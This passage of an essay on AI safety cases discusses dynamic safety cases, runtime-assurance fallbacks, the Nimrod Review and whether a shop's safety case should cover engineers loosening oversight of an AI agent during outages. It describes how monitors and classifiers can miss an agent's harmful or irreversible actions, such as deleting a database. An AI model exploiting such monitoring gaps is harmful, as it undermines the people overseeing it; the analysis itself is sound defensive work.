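*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a safety case up to date while the system runs. A developer writes the safety case in a form that software can check, and links its claims to measurements with thresholds. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument or change the system. The paper demonstrates the method on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

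The shop could link its claim to the number of actions per day. At 13,000, the program would warn the engineer that the safety case no longer holds, even if the agent was still in auto mode. An engineer who watches only the mode would miss this failure.

The method needs quick measurements, but the most important quantities are often slow to measure. With the classifier on, the agent takes a harmful action only about once every six or seven weeks, so a few hours of data from an outage would not show whether the rate had doubled. The shop also cannot count the dangerous commands that the classifier missed until somebody discovers the damage. Workload, blocks per hour and failed commands are quicker to measure, but they are only indirect signs of danger.

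An unforeseen crisis may leave every measurement within its threshold. For example, a fault that makes the agent charge customers twice might not increase the workload or the number of blocks. Even when the software gives a warning, it can only show that an argument has failed. People still have to write a better one, and they are unlikely to finish before the service is back.

#### A simple controller that takes over

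*Runtime assurance* lets engineers run a complicated system without proving that it is safe. A monitor checks that the system stays within a boundary, and if the system reaches it, a simpler, thoroughly verified controller takes over. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller used sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller used the older, better-understood control laws of the 747.

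The engineers have to place the boundary well short of the danger. When an aircraft is about to stall, it may be too late for any controller to save it, so the simple controller has to take over while recovery is still possible.

In the shop example, the agent is the complicated system. The monitor might watch the share of payments that fail and the number of servers out of service. If either crossed its limit, a short, tested script would cut off the agent and put up a page asking customers to try again later. The safety case would then need evidence about the monitor and the script, and much less about the agent. While both measures stayed within their limits, the agent's oversight level would matter less, so the engineer could loosen it with less effect on the safety case.

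This requires a boundary that the monitor can measure in time, a fallback that works, and a safe state for the fallback to reach. A crisis can remove any of these. Corrupted payment records may not show up in the share of failed payments, so the monitor would not react. Some actions, such as deleting a database, cross the boundary in one step, so the fallback comes too late. The fault that caused the outage may also have disabled the fallback, much as the backup payment processor in the sample record rejected the shop's login.

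Waymo's cars had no safe state in the San Francisco blackout, because stopping to wait put some of them in the way of emergency crews. Engineers who choose a fallback should ask whether it would still be safe if every copy of the system used it at once.

### The Nimrod safety case

A range approved in advance is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, and organisations can also be under pressure when they write that analysis. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

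The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the key dangers and was "riddled with errors". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became essentially a paperwork exercise, according to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

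In a later speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that major reorganisation and funding cuts had also distracted the Ministry between 2000 and 2005. His review found similar causes behind the loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia. Those listed in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* include staff cuts, constant organisational change, normalisation of deviance and "success-engendered optimism".

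This pressure built up over years, whereas the engineer at the shop has minutes, so the Nimrod is not an example of loosening oversight in a crisis. It does show a different weakness in the undermining argument, which works only if the safety case supported its claim until somebody changed the level. If the case never supported its claim, the change could not have undermined it, and carefully keeping to level L would not have made the organisation any safer.

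One part of the Nimrod's history resembles a loosening that became permanent. The Royal Air Force first fitted its Nimrods for air-to-air refuelling hurriedly in 1982, for the Falklands War, and made the modification permanent in about 1989. Investigators later concluded that fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct during or after refuelling. The safety case was an opportunity to examine the modified aircraft, including the wartime additions, but its writers missed the danger.

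Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists his complaints, including that companies wrote them to give the desired answer, left out the people who operated the equipment, and did not keep them up to date. All three could easily happen with a pre-approved range of oversight levels for an AI agent. A team that has found approvals annoying for months may write a range that includes every level it would like to use, and cite 75 uneventful outages as evidence.

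An outside reviewer would help, though the Nimrod had an independent adviser and was still lost. The shop could also check whether the analysis has ever changed anybody's plans. If the team proposed six looser levels and found all six acceptable without conditions, it may well have reached its conclusion before doing the analysis. Asking the engineers on call would be another useful test, since they are the most likely to know, for example, that nobody has tried the backup processor's login since the password changed.

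### Whether the original case should cover loosening

A safety case that assumes auto mode usually also assumes, without stating it, that nobody will select a looser mode. That assumption may be the weakest part of the shop's safety case. People most want to loosen oversight in a crisis, which is also when the safety case is least reliable, because the workload, the attempt rate and the catch rate may all have changed.

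One can reasonably object to including every setting that somebody could choose in the safety case. Almost any agent would be unsafe in some mode, so the shop could never finish the case. A detailed analysis of looser modes might also encourage people to use them. An engineer who would have hesitated to switch off the classifier may do it readily after reading that the shop has approved it for two hours.

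Designers of dangerous equipment routinely plan for foreseeable mistakes by its operators, and a tired engineer loosening oversight at 3 a.m. is a foreseeable mistake. Whether the safety case should cover it should depend on what prevents it. If administrators have disabled bypass mode and the engineer cannot re-enable it, the shop can leave bypass out of its calculations. The case then needs to claim that the block works and support that claim with evidence, such as a monthly attempt to start a session in bypass mode. If only a written policy forbids the mode, the shop should assume that somebody will eventually use it and calculate the result.

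At 20,000 actions a day with no check, the shop stays within its weekly target for about ten hours, so one two-hour exception would not break the claim if the other assumptions held. This gives the shop a reason to set a two-hour expiry time rather than pick a round number. If the calculation had given ten minutes instead, the shop would have good reason to disable the mode before the next outage.

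Some crises will still call for an oversight level that the shop has not analysed. Whoever has the authority to choose such a level should do so knowing that the safety case no longer applies, and the record should include this. Otherwise the next engineer may find that the shop once ran the agent unchecked for a whole night and assume somebody had shown this to be safe.
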